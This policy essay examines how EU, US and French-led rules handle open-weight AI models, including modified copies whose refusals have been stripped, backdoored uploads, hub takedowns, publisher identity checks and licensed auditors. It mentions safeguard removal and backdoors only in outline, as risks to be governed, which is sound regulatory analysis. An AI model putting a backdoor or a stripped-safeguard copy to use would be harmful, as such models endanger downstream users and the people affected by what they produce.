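The law doesn't require anyone to scan an uploaded model for malicious code before the public can download it, though Hugging Face does so voluntarily. It also doesn't require anyone to check whether the uploader changed anything besides the model's refusals, such as by adding a backdoor. The only compulsory safety test that is informative about the modified copy is the one on the original, which should show how dangerous the model's abilities are. It is unclear how far the original developer must plan for others removing the safeguards, but its duty to assess risks extends to the model's use, and the thousands of uncensored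 models on Hugging Face make such removal easy to foresee.

After a complaint, the hub has to decide whether the copy is illegal. This is fairly easy for malware but not for a model that answers dangerous questions, where the hub will probably fall back on its own rules. Hugging Face did this in 2022 when it blocked GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum, before it had a policy for such cases.

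A person harmed by an open model may have nobody to sue. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exclude free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a product containing the model is easier to hold liable, so it has a reason to examine the model first.

The law is stricter if the copy produces sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the AI Act has banned AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that predictably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to these bans, which protect the people depicted, whatever the user wants. Because the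 bans cover systems rather than models, courts may have to decide whether they apply to a file of weights or only to an app that runs it.

### The United States and the Paris Call

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

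SB 53 applies to open and closed models alike. Large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law imposes no duties on hubs, and the anonymous uploader in the example would have none of the duties that depend on revenue.

Federal policy has favoured open models. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release them, and an executive order that December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. The Commerce Department set up CAISI to work with companies on voluntary testing. CAISI can test open models without a company's cooperation because it can download the weights. But testing may start only after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, and a bad result doesn't oblige the publisher or the hub to do anything.

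In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. The signers include Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would make results easier to compare than the two very different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3.

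The developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledged that people can remove safeguards from open models and that this risk should be addressed without losing the benefits of open weights, but they didn't say how. They also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes every copy on somebody else's machine. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba and Z.ai, which all publish open models, didn't sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power.

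### Copies that nobody can recall

The strongest practical objection to regulating open models is that authorities can't undo a release. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. But a recall doesn't work on copies other people hold, and lawmakers seem to have accepted this. In the preamble to the July amendment, they said corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and named open-source releases as an example.

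Removing a model from a hub can still prevent later downloads. If a model would attract 1,000 downloads a day for 60 days, removing it after three days prevents 95% of those downloads. This helps a lot when users don't know the model is harmful, as with the fake Privacy Filter. It helps much less when users want the dangerous model, because they will look for another copy, and one of the first 3,000 downloaders can easily upload it again. Hubs could share fingerprints of banned files to block re-uploads, but changing a single number in the weights produces a new fingerprint.

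Hubs could do better at the other half of a recall, warning people who already have the product. They could notify every account that downloaded a faulty model, and programs that run models could check a public list of withdrawn files before loading one. This would help a company that unknowingly uses a model with a backdoor, but a criminal would ignore the warning.

Checks for dangerous abilities have to happen before an open model is released, because it cannot be recalled afterward. This is a reason not to rely on takedowns, and it makes early testing more valuable than it is for a closed model, whose owner can fix a mistake the next day.

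### Publishers abroad

Publishers could also move to countries with weaker laws. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but it is difficult to collect a fine from a company with no European business. Providers of most open models aren't required to have a representative in the EU whom the authorities could contact.

The EU AI Act puts some duties on companies that can't easily leave Europe. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if a publisher outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model there, and a company builds it into a European product anyway, that company is treated as the model's provider. The company has customers and assets in Europe, so it has a reason to ask what it is using.

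Regulators can also apply the law to hubs, because publishers want to be where the users are. Gorwa and Veale call Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, and it has offices in the United States and France. But strict rules for one hub would drive some publishers to other hubs. Gorwa and Veale's 2023 survey of model marketplaces already included a peer-to-peer network with no known jurisdiction and no content policy. Somebody looking for an uncensored model would probably follow the publishers there, but a hospital looking for a translation model probably wouldn't. Rules for hubs could therefore protect ordinary users fairly well without keeping dangerous models away from people who want them.

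### Publisher identity

Lawmakers could require hubs to verify who publishes a model, while letting the publisher keep a pseudonym on the public page. The DSA sets a precedent by requiring online marketplaces to collect the identity of traders who sell to consumers. That rule doesn't cover publishers who give models away as a hobby, because they aren't traders.

The honesty condition from the theory of reputation shows what this might achieve. Let F be the fine for cheating, and q the chance that the authorities can find the publisher and collect the fine once users have discovered the cheat. Honesty then pays if

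g ≤ p[δ(π − π₀)/(1 − δ) + qF]

Only a fine can deter an anonymous publisher with no reputation to lose. The attacker who passed off mining software as Qwen2 models earned about $5,000. Suppose the fine is $100,000 and users discover half of such attacks. If the authorities can identify 2% of publishers, the expected fine is $1,000 and the attack is still profitable. Identity checks that raise that share to 40% would raise the expected fine to $20,000, more than the attacker earned. But if users discover a backdoor only 5% of the time, the expected fine is $2,000 even with the identity checks, so a publisher who gains $5,000 from it would still go ahead.

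The law can therefore give anonymous publishers something to lose, but it depends on detection almost as much as reputation does. Professional criminals may also use stolen identities, and some honest publishers have good reason to hide from their own governments. A certified pseudonym like the one Friedman and Resnick proposed would protect those honest publishers better than having a hub keep copies of their passports, but a court would need the power to order the certifier to reveal a name.

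### Licensed auditors

Governments have few testers, so the law could license private companies to test models and require publishers of the riskiest models to hire one. The EU already uses this arrangement for many physical products and plans to use it for some high-risk AI systems. It doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor.

If publishers choose and pay their auditor, they may look for a lenient one. A regulator could assign auditors at random and plant faults to check whether they find them. Training and licensing enough auditors would also take time. In the July amendment, lawmakers said that late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for some high-risk systems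 until December 2027 and for others until August 2028.

### Duties that grow with capability

Cost is a serious objection to testing every model. If an audit costs $50,000 and 2,500 new models appear on Hugging Face each day, auditing them all would cost about $46 billion a year. Students and hobbyists would stop publishing, much as strict licensing can keep capable tradespeople out of home repair. Auditing only the 50 most capable new models each year would cost $2.5 million, which their developers could easily afford.

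The EU and California both follow this logic, but they mainly measure capability by the amount of computation used in training. This measure is useful because developers know the figure before release. It becomes less reliable as they learn to train equally capable models with less computation, so the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold matters. California's revenue test has a different weakness, because a small company can publish a model as dangerous as a large company's.

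Thresholds also work poorly for modified copies. The anonymous uploader used about a millionth of the computation needed to count as a provider, yet removed all of the original developer's protections. A threshold low enough to cover this change would also cover nearly everyone who adapts a model for a harmless purpose, such as writing better Finnish. A narrower rule could apply only to copies of models designated as presenting systemic risk. Hubs would hold these copies for a day or two while they scanned the files and checked the uploader's identity, and the original developer would have to show before release that the model is acceptably safe even without its refusals. If it isn't, the developer could still offer the model as a service without publishing the weights.
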